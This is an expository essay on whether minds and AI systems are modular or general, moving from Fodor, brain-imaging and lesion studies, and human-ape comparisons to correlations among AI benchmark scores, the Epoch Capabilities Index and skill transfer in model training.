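A module on Fodor's checklist is fast, automatic and closed off from the rest of the mind. It also has its own place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that its intermediate steps never reach consciousness, and that its results are fairly simple, such as "dog" but not "proton". Fodor required a module to have most of the nine features on the checklist, but not all of them. Understanding speech fits the checklist well. It is automatic, since English speakers can't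 hear English as mere noise, and it develops on a schedule, since children generally start with single words at about twelve months and reach complex grammar at about two years.

Fodor modelled his view of reasoning on science, where a finding in botany can bear on a question in astronomy. For example, in 2012 Fusa Miyake and colleagues found a sharp rise in radioactive carbon in Japanese cedar rings from the years 774 and 775, which most researchers now attribute to a huge solar storm. Scientists also judge a theory by how well it fits everything else they believe. A module closed off from the rest of what a person knows could do neither. Fodor thought everyday reasoning was similar, and he concluded that the more widely a mental process draws on what a person knows, the less anybody understands it.

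### Massive modularity

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the philosopher Peter Carruthers all reject Fodor's view that part of the mind is general. They defend "massive modularity", the thesis that modules also do our reasoning, planning and deciding. Cosmides and Tooby, who helped to found their field, argued that our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food and choosing mates, and that a specialised device would solve each one faster and more reliably than a general device.

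Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The cards show A, K, 4 and 7. To check the rule you have to turn over A and 7, but most people choose wrongly. In another version, each card describes someone in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19. When Richard Griggs and James Cox tried this version in 1982, nearly three-quarters of their students solved it, though none solved an abstract version.

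Cosmides attributed such differences to a module for catching cheats. But the rule about vowels describes the cards and might be false, whereas the rule about beer is an order, which still applies when someone breaks it. People may simply find it easier to look for someone breaking an order than to check whether a description is true. Evidence from brain injuries doesn't give the module much support either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social difficulties, so nobody has found a patient who lost only the supposed module.

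Carruthers argues more generally that because complex organisms evolve in small steps, their parts must be able to change independently. Critics reply that many parts can't. The number of lungs depends on the same processes that make the body symmetrical, and brain areas tend to grow together, so natural selection can't easily enlarge one by itself. Carruthers also argues that a mind that consulted everything it knew would never finish thinking, so each part must have limited access to information. But just as a librarian can reach any book without reading them all, part of a mind could have access to everything the mind knows without consulting all of it.

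Coordination is another problem for the thesis. Something has to send each problem to the right module, and a device that can sort every kind of problem isn't specialised. The anthropologist Clark Barrett suggests that modules could work like enzymes, which float among many kinds of molecule in a cell and act only on the ones that fit them. Each module would take the problems that suit it from a common pool. This might work, but the pool would be a general facility that every module depends on.

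Carruthers gave up most of Fodor's criteria for a module in answering his critics. His modules can use some outside information and share parts with each other, and he describes the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular". Shared parts would help explain why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. They would also make it harder to improve one module without affecting others, so this weaker thesis offers little support for forecasts in which developers add separate abilities one at a time.

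Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Selected Modules*, object that any modules in the adult mind develop over a long period from less modular abilities in infancy. If they are right, finding a specialised region in an adult brain doesn't show that the region evolved for its present function.

### Regions for faces, words and sentences

The best-known specialised region is the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described in 1997. They scanned 15 people who were looking at faces and other objects, using functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, and found the patch in 12 of them. Doris Tsao and colleagues later recorded from single neurons in a similar patch in macaques, and 97% of the neurons that responded to images were selective for faces. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and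 colleagues reported that when they passed a weak current through this part of a patient's brain, the patient saw Parvizi's face change into somebody else's, while everything else in the room looked the same.

Even so, the face area responds to things other than faces. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues found in 2000 that it becomes more active when bird experts look at birds and car experts look at cars. Experience also seems necessary for the area to develop. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques without letting them see any faces. The monkeys developed patches for hands but none for faces.

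Reading is an even clearer example of learned specialisation. In nearly all literate people, a patch of cortex in roughly the same place responds strongly to written words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so this patch can't have evolved for reading. Evolution supplied suitable tissue and connections, and the patch becomes specialised for written words as a person learns to read.

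Language also has a specialised network. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, finds it in each person by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of nonsense words. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a study from her laboratory, used this method to test whether people reason in language. Groups of 17 to 23 healthy adults solved puzzles in a scanner. In some puzzles, they looked for the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. In others, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises, or picked the odd one out among four patterns. Activity in the language network rose little or not at all in harder versions of the puzzles, which required more reasoning.

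Kean and colleagues also tested two people, S.A. and G.S., with extensive damage to the language areas. Both did no better than chance at understanding sentences. Yet they solved the number puzzles as well as healthy people, and scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a standard test of completing patterns. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *separating logic and language* reports that they could use gestures or a sketch to explain the rules they had found.

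Researchers disagree about whether such patients have lost language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* distinguishes people who have mainly lost grammar from people who can't even match a word to a picture. The second group reasons badly, perhaps because they can no longer talk to themselves silently. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, S.A. did well at matching words to pictures and could write the names of 24 of 60 pictured items, so the case shows that someone can reason without much grammar, but not that anyone can reason without words. The scans of healthy people don't have this weakness, and are good evidence that adults do this kind of reasoning mostly outside the language network, though children may still need language to learn how.

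### A network for hard problems

John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, thinks that one large network in the brain is general. Many kinds of difficult task increase activity in the same parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and upper back of the brain. He calls these regions the multiple-demand network. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* (Mione, Prins and colleagues, 2026), which Duncan co-wrote, describes nine patches that become active when people, for example, hold items in memory or mentally rotate shapes. Duncan and his colleagues suggest that the patches have access to different kinds of information, and that strong connections between them let the brain combine this information into a model of the task.

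Specialised and general regions can be very close together. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* uses about eight hours of scans from each of ten people. In the frontal lobes, networks for language and for thinking about other people lay beside networks for general control, with sharp borders between them. These borders disappear when researchers average many brains, because the patches are in slightly different places in each person.

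However, a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so researchers also study people with brain damage. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues examined 80 such patients. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying much on knowledge. The team compared each patient's puzzle scores with those predicted from their age and estimated IQ before the injury. They then used scans of healthy people to estimate how much of each patient's damage fell within the multiple-demand and language networks.

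Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.30. For damage to the language network, the correlation was only 0.04. When patients had to list words beginning with a given letter, only language damage predicted poor performance. This reversal rules out the explanation that larger injuries make people worse at everything. But a correlation of −0.30 means that damage to the multiple-demand network accounted for only about 9% of the differences in how much fluid intelligence patients had lost.

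A larger study didn't find the effect. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave 12 pattern puzzles to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved 8.1, those with left frontal damage 7.7, and those with right frontal damage 6.5. The extent of damage to the multiple-demand network made no significant difference to scores once the researchers allowed for age and earlier IQ. They concluded that a mainly right frontal network is critical for fluid intelligence, rather than a wider one that includes the parietal lobes.

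This evidence against Duncan is weaker than it looks. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to his network, so the comparison group was very small. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured damage to the network as the share of each patient's injury that lay inside it. Suppose one patient has lost 2 cubic centimetres of tissue, all of it in the network, and another has lost 40, half of it in the network. The first scores 100% and the second 50%, although the second has lost ten times as much of the network. Woolgar and colleagues avoided this problem by using the volume of damage.

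*A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) found that right frontal damage affected several kinds of reasoning. Some of the questions had no definite answer. For example, if Sarah is smarter than both Diane and Heather, we can't tell whether Diane is smarter than Heather. Patients with right frontal damage answered 48% of these correctly, about what guessing would give, compared with 66% for left frontal patients and 76% for healthy people. But left frontal patients did worse at listing words beginning with S, and at naming the colour of the ink in which a word was printed. Damage to different parts of the frontal lobes can therefore impair performance on different demanding tasks.

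In Kean and colleagues' study, different kinds of reasoning also used different brain regions. The multiple-demand network became more active when people had to discover a rule, but not when they had to make a harder deduction. Harder deductions instead used regions outside both that network and the language network. So the general part of the human brain is probably several networks that each help with many tasks, much as process overlap theory would predict.

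These networks can't do much without information from specialised regions. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) linked the g factor in 241 patients to particular frontal and parietal areas and the fibres that connect them. It suggests that general intelligence depends on connections that combine verbal, spatial and other processes. If so, a brain could have thousands of specialised parts, as Hanson thinks, and still have a few places where an improvement would help with most tasks.

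### One kind of cortex

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, looks fairly similar throughout. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation, and that areas do different jobs because they have different connections. Jacob Cannell, in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, develops this into a theory of the whole brain. He thinks evolution provides a learning method, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. In his view, people learn everything else, including most of the abilities that Cosmides and Tooby would explain with evolved modules.

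One of Cannell's arguments is that the genome can hold only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would need about 3.6 quadrillion bits, or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore rely on general rules, such as which types of cell should connect, and leave many details to experience or chance. But general rules can still produce specialised structures such as the liver, whose cells genes don't list individually either.

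Cannell's most striking evidence is a 2000 study in which Jitendra Sharma and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to see, though not as well as normal ferrets. Similarly, blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes process these sounds partly in what would usually be visual cortex.

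These results show that cortex is flexible, but they don't rule out inborn specialisation. Ferrets' ancestors could both see and hear, and ferret cortex may contain inborn methods that suit either sense. Brain areas also have much the same layout from person to person, though defenders of universal learning can reply that this layout saves wiring, so similar brains with similar inputs will develop similar layouts. The structure of cortex is also only approximately uniform. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in 2008 that the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortex varies about threefold across primate species.

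The behaviour of newborn animals suggests that not all complex behaviour is learned. A foal usually stands within about an hour of birth and walks soon afterwards, which leaves little time for trial and error. Much of the circuitry for walking is in the spinal cord and brainstem, so the cortex could still be a general learner, but foals show that a working brain needs more than a learning algorithm. Regions below the cortex also help to produce hunger, pain and fear, which influence what an animal learns. Byrnes accepts this, and thinks that a large learning system works alongside a smaller, mostly inborn system that steers it.

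Cannell and his opponents both expect an adult brain to have specialised parts, but they disagree about where those parts come from. The reading area shows that learning can create at least some of them. If learning also creates most of the others, we can learn little about how many parts AI developers would have to design by counting the brain's specialised parts.

### Toddlers, apes and neuron counts

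The difference between humans and chimpanzees doesn't by itself show whether humans gained a new ability or more of an old one. The two species had a common ancestor roughly six or seven million years ago, and only humans have built telescopes. Human evolution is a tempting precedent for AI because it is the only known case in which a species developed science.

Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2007) compared 105 children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. All of them took the same 16 tests. Some concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, while others concerned social skills, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. The average scores were:

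| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

If human intelligence were just more general ability, we might expect the children to lead the apes by similar amounts on the physical and social tests. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others. Critics point out that humans demonstrated the social tasks, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children had also grown up in human families. These are serious objections to the size of the social gap, but they don't explain why toddlers were no better than chimpanzees at the physical tests.

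Other animals may have some general intelligence too. *The evolution of general intelligence*, by Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017), reviews studies in which individual mice or primates that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For example, William Hopkins and colleagues found this pattern in 99 chimpanzees in 2014. Burkart and colleagues think most animal minds combine inborn modules with skills that become automatic through learning. But the evidence for general intelligence is much weaker in other animals than in humans. A 2020 meta-analysis of 44 studies, covering 25 species, by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues found an average correlation between tests of just under 0.2. And as Thomson showed with dice, a positive correlation needn't come from a single capacity.

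Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is basically a large primate brain. She estimates the number of neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected in a primate brain of its size. About 16 billion are in the cortex, compared with perhaps six or seven billion in a chimpanzee's. African elephants have about 257 billion neurons, but fewer than six billion are in the cortex.

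These counts fit the idea that more cortical neurons make an animal more intelligent, but long-finned pilot whales may be an important exception. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that these whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex (the largest part of the cortex), more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel doubts such high figures for whales. If the figures are correct, the number of neurons alone can't explain what humans do.

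Humans may also share their general control network with other primates. Mione and colleagues scanned people and two macaques while they solved mazes on a screen. Several of the active regions matched, but the monkeys had one large active patch on the outer side of the frontal lobe where humans have several distinct ones. Only one of the monkeys showed activity in the parietal lobe. The sample is small, but it suggests that evolution enlarged and divided an existing network.

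### What culture added

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks we overestimate how much human success depends on individual intelligence. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They copied the local Yandruwandha people by eating a fern called nardoo, but didn't follow the full method of preparing it, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker although they were eating plenty, and both died. The Yandruwandha could prepare nardoo safely without understanding the chemistry, because people had refined the method over many generations and passed it on.

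Henrich calls this cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps most of what earlier ones learned and adds a little more. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues tested for it with a puzzle box that had three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. Children aged three and four had two and a half hours, and in five of their eight groups at least two children reached it. The children taught and copied each other and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees hardly did.

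A simple model shows how a small improvement in copying could have a very large effect. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction f of the skills it inherits and invents c new ones. The number of skills, K, stops growing when inventions just replace losses:

$$K = fK + c, \quad \text{so} \quad K = \frac{c}{1-f}$$

If each generation invents 10 skills and keeps 50% of the old ones, the total levels off at 20. At 90% it levels off at 100, and at 99% at 1,000. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the number of skills by ten, though nobody has become more inventive. At 99%, a culture that starts with nothing needs about 100 generations, or 2,500 years, to get 63% of the way to its limit. This slow growth could explain why people with modern brains lived for so long without cities or science.

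Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes raised among humans don't learn to do science. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a chimpanzee, Gua, with their baby son Donald. Gua never learned to speak, but Donald began to imitate her food calls. Some genetic difference must make human children better at learning from others.

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks this difference could be quite small. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that children acquire even imitation and the ability to understand other minds largely through culture, much as they learn to read. She thinks genes provide a friendlier temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory. Her view gained some support in 2016, when Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported finding no sign of imitation in 106 babies tested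 repeatedly during their first nine weeks. Earlier studies had suggested that babies could imitate from birth. Henrich gives evolution a larger role, because he thinks culture favoured genes for better social learning.

Three readings of human evolution are therefore possible, and they have different implications for AI. The first is that humans gained a new faculty. Noam Chomsky, for instance, thinks a small genetic change gave our ancestors an operation for combining ideas without limit, which made language possible. If something like this is true, and AI still lacks the faculty, one discovery could produce a jump. But nobody has identified such a faculty in the brain, and the similarities between human and ape brains are some evidence against one.

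If the human brain is just a scaled-up primate brain, human intelligence required no new component, and a larger AI system might likewise gain ability without a new idea. A modest increase in size could still produce a dramatic change, since humans have only two or three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. But developers usually enlarge AI systems in steps and test them at each one, so they would probably anticipate much of the improvement.

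The cultural reading fits the evidence best, as long as it includes a larger brain and some inherited talent for social learning. On this reading, what a species can achieve can jump without a matching jump in its members' intelligence. AI systems already learn from human culture through training on our writing, so they don't have to accumulate that knowledge slowly as we did. They could also gain something like a culture of their own if many copies began to share what they learned, since computers can copy information almost perfectly. That could produce very rapid progress without any new mental ability.

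Christiano gave a reason in 2018 to doubt that AI would repeat the sudden jump in ability that humans made. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology or accumulate culture, so a small change could leave our ancestors much better at both. But AI developers try to make their systems useful, and they would have a strong incentive to improve such abilities as soon as they could. His argument is convincing for abilities that developers know how to measure, but weaker for learning that thousands of copies of a system share over months, which a developer who tests one copy for an afternoon could miss.

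## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

Researchers can ask whether AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, as Spearman asked about schoolchildren and their tests.

The abilities of AI systems do rise together, and more strongly than people's do. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests in subjects such as arithmetic, common sense, history and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

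Some of the difference comes from the tests. A model can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired, so luck affects its score less. All twelve tests also used text, and three tests of knowledge were so similar that they correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. But the tests probably don't explain all of the difference, because even the verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor measures intelligence or just achievement, meaning how much useful material a model absorbed in training.

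Later samples gave similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found that the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance among 96 entries on a leaderboard from July 2026, which included tests of professional work as well as academic questions. Some of the entries were the same model at different settings.

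Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares benchmarks by rank correlation, which measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. The median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 when both are in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 when they are in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

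Not every study finds a single factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues, including Andrew Conway, who co-developed process overlap theory, found three factors in the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Whether abilities appear to rise together also depends on the tests used. For example, *Triangulating LLM Progress* (2025) reports that models with better working memory and emotional intelligence do better at interactive games, but it reports no significant link between those skills and scores on large question-answering tests.

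The ADeLe Team, who developed another way of measuring AI abilities, give a more basic reason for caution, which is that factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. A general factor could therefore look very strong even if no language model had a long-term memory of its own.

They instead choose 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and rate how much of each a question demands. They can then predict which questions a model will get right. Given one question that a model solved and one that it failed, both from kinds of task not used to make the predictions, the method picks the solved one about 80% of the time on average. These predictions are useful for deciding where to use a model, but they don't show that the model contains 18 separate mechanisms.

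### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most models have taken only a few of the available benchmarks, so a simple average of their scores would be misleading. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how the Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this. It gives each model a single ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The predicted score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

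where α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The table shows what the formula predicts for three imaginary models on two benchmarks, with α set to 2:

| Ability | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2% |
| 2 | 98% | 12% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50% |

The easy benchmark hardly separates the second model from the third, while the hard one separates them clearly. If enough models have scores on both, a computer can estimate how much harder one benchmark is than the other, and then compare models that have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores in a complete table.

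The calculation produces one number for each model whether or not there is one ability behind it. The number is evidence of a single ability only to the extent that it predicts the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some errors were consistent. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

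The index also depends on what people have chosen to test. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of benchmarks probably favours mathematics and reasoning.

### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham examined what remains in benchmark scores after accounting for the general factor. The first principal component captured about half the variance, less than in the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it resembled an average across the benchmarks.

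A second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored highly on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's associated this combination with Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would each produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and developers have to work on each separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

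A made-up example shows why the scores look so similar in both worlds. Suppose mathematics and programming have nothing in common, and each developer divides its budget between them. Budgets are much larger in 2025 than in 2023:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 10 | 20 |
| B (2023) | 20 | 10 |
| C (2025) | 50 | 60 |
| D (2025) | 60 | 50 |

In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at programming. But across all four models in the table, the correlation between the two abilities is 0.88, and the first principal component, a general factor that reflects the size of the budget, accounts for 94% of the variance.

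This differs from the explanations of g in people. In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same unrelated modules. In the contingent world, tests could share nothing and still correlate, because the same company pays to improve performance on each.

Burnham treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and its models didn't become equally exceptional at mathematics. Burnham gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, though they might spend the money even if training on one task helped with others. One possible test is to see whether the general factor predicts scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

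In the deep world, a discovery that improved one important ability would also improve the rest, which makes a jump more plausible. In the contingent world, progress could still be broad and fast, but only while developers could afford to work on all the abilities. A cut in spending on one ability would slow that ability first.

### Comparing models of the same age and size

The made-up table also shows why combining models from different years is risky. Almost any model from 2025 beats almost any model from 2019 at everything, so including both will raise every correlation. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks includes models released from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024, so the second benchmark's ranking can more easily differ from the rankings on other tests.

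Krakauer tried to avoid the problem by dividing models into periods. Using four benchmarks, he found that the first component's share of the variance fell as developers' methods became more varied:

| Period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks the general factor weakened because laboratories no longer all took the same approach. Some used reasoning and outside tools, for example, while others relied more on what a model had learned in training.

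Four models are far too few to establish this. If scores follow a bell curve, two unrelated tests given to four test-takers are equally likely to show any correlation between −1 and 1, so they have a one-in-four chance of correlating above 0.5. Even with eight models, randomly shuffled scores in Krakauer's own check gave a first component above 61% one time in twenty. The four benchmarks were also fairly old by late 2024, and the best models were close to the maximum on some of them, which alone would weaken the correlations. The fall from 92% to 80% is less vulnerable to these problems, but it is still based on only fifteen models.

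Krakauer also subtracted the general component from each model's scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, which he takes as a sign that models trade one ability for another. But the subtraction itself creates negative correlations. A student who scores above their own average in one subject must score below it in another. With five equally weighted tests, the subtraction alone should produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

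The exceptions were competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which remained positively correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. There may be two clusters of ability underneath the general factor, though this analysis used only 19 models.

Another approach is to keep all the models and adjust statistically for their age. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could be zero. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead of age, and the average rank correlation between 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

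These adjustments don't show that the general factor is an illusion. If making a model larger improves all its abilities, as Alexander believes, then size is one of the shared causes we are looking for, and adjusting for it removes part of the evidence. Newer models in the deep world would also have more of the single underlying ability, and adjusting for age would hide this. The adjusted figures are more useful to someone choosing between two current models than to someone asking why models improve.

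The number of factors can also depend on the assumed shape of the relationship between ability and scores. When Kearns assumed a straight line, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. When he assumed an S-shaped curve, as the Epoch index does, two large factors accounted for about 41% and 36%. This happened whether or not he included model size. The same scores can therefore support a description with one main ability or two.

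A better check may be to hide one benchmark and predict its scores from the others. Zhu did this for four benchmarks of professional and agentic work. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better than the average only with linear methods, which fitted the data best. One number therefore accounts for most of the difference between current models, though there is probably a little more structure.

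### People and models in the opposite order

A single scale of ability works much less well when it includes people as well as AI systems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, educated people outside the relevant field score about 22%, which is no better than guessing. Experts score about 81%, and the best models score about 95%. On some puzzles with coloured grids or simple physical scenes, however, most people score nearly 100%, while many of the models that beat them at science do badly.

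No single number for ability can account for both results. Under the formula behind the Epoch index, whoever has more ability should score higher on every benchmark, so a model with enough ability to beat most people at science should also beat them at the puzzles.

In September 2026, researchers extended the index by adding several groups of people as test-takers and scoring each test-taker on four abilities. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks carried out by agents, and older question-answering tests. The best models beat every human group in scientific knowledge. In abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts.

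The four-ability version predicted missing scores much better than the one-number version, but this doesn't mean there are exactly four abilities. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six for each test-taker. When the researchers ran the calculation several times, it gave different sets of abilities until they assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. The opposite rankings are much more certain, because they are visible in the original scores.

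Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast when they adapted three psychological tests for ten models. In one, the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Tests like this are among the best measures of general ability in people, but the models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. Ten models is a small sample, but this is the kind of unusual test that Burnham suggested looking for, and the general factor didn't predict the models' scores on it.

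In another test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes needlessly. People's main difficulty was remembering where they had looked, and they scored about 98% when the researchers gave them a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 63% to 99% in one version when the same information also appeared as text. For many models, general reasoning ability was therefore much less useful when the problem came as an image.

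### Whether practice at one skill improves others

Training experiments can show whether abilities rise together for a deep reason or a contingent one, which correlations can't do. If a developer trains a model only on programming and it also gets better at mathematics, the two abilities have something in common.

In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues compared models trained only on text with models also trained on code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%, and made the models about 12 times better at programming. Some of the benefit of training on code transferred to other abilities, but it was tiny compared with the direct effect on programming.

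Skills learned in later training can transfer more. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on programming puzzles it generated itself, such as working out what a short program would output or which input would produce a given output. Its average score on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points, and a related model that had already specialised in code gained 15.2. Other coding models trained with more conventional reinforcement learning gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. How far a skill transfers seems to depend heavily on how the model practises it.

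Some of this improvement may have come from bringing out abilities the model already had. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen, by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have encouraged some useful habit the model had picked up earlier. The method generally didn't work on other families of models.

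Also in 2025, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues tested how well reinforcement learning transfers across six subjects. Models improved easily at mathematics, coding and science when the training problems came from other subjects. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables unless they practised them directly. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' earlier training, which includes a lot of mathematics, code and science. If they are right, reinforcement learning transfers best to abilities a model has already partly learned, which puts these models somewhere between Burnham's two worlds.

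Training a model in one area can also make it worse at others. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that did well at mathematics didn't carry their gains over to other areas. They then trained one model on mathematics problems in two ways. Imitating worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while reinforcement learning improved it in other areas too. A developer can therefore add an ability without damaging the others, but only with the right training method.

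These experiments used models far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. Larger models may transfer more of what they learn between subjects, and companies rarely publish comparable experiments on their best systems. So far, the evidence is against both the view that all abilities rise together and the view that each must be trained separately. Training on one subject often helps with related ones, but developers still have reason to pay for training in each area they care about.

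### Specialised parts inside trained networks

Researchers can also look for modules directly by switching off parts of an artificial network and seeing what happens. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied Fedorenko's comparison of sentences with nonsense words to 18 language models to find the units that responded most strongly to sentences. Switching off these units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units did not. The researchers found similar networks for reasoning and for understanding other people in some models but not in others.

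The models developed their language units as they learned to predict text, much as a child's brain develops a reading area. Nobody designed these units, which supports the idea that a general training method can produce specialised parts. But the differences between models suggest that training doesn't always produce the same ones.

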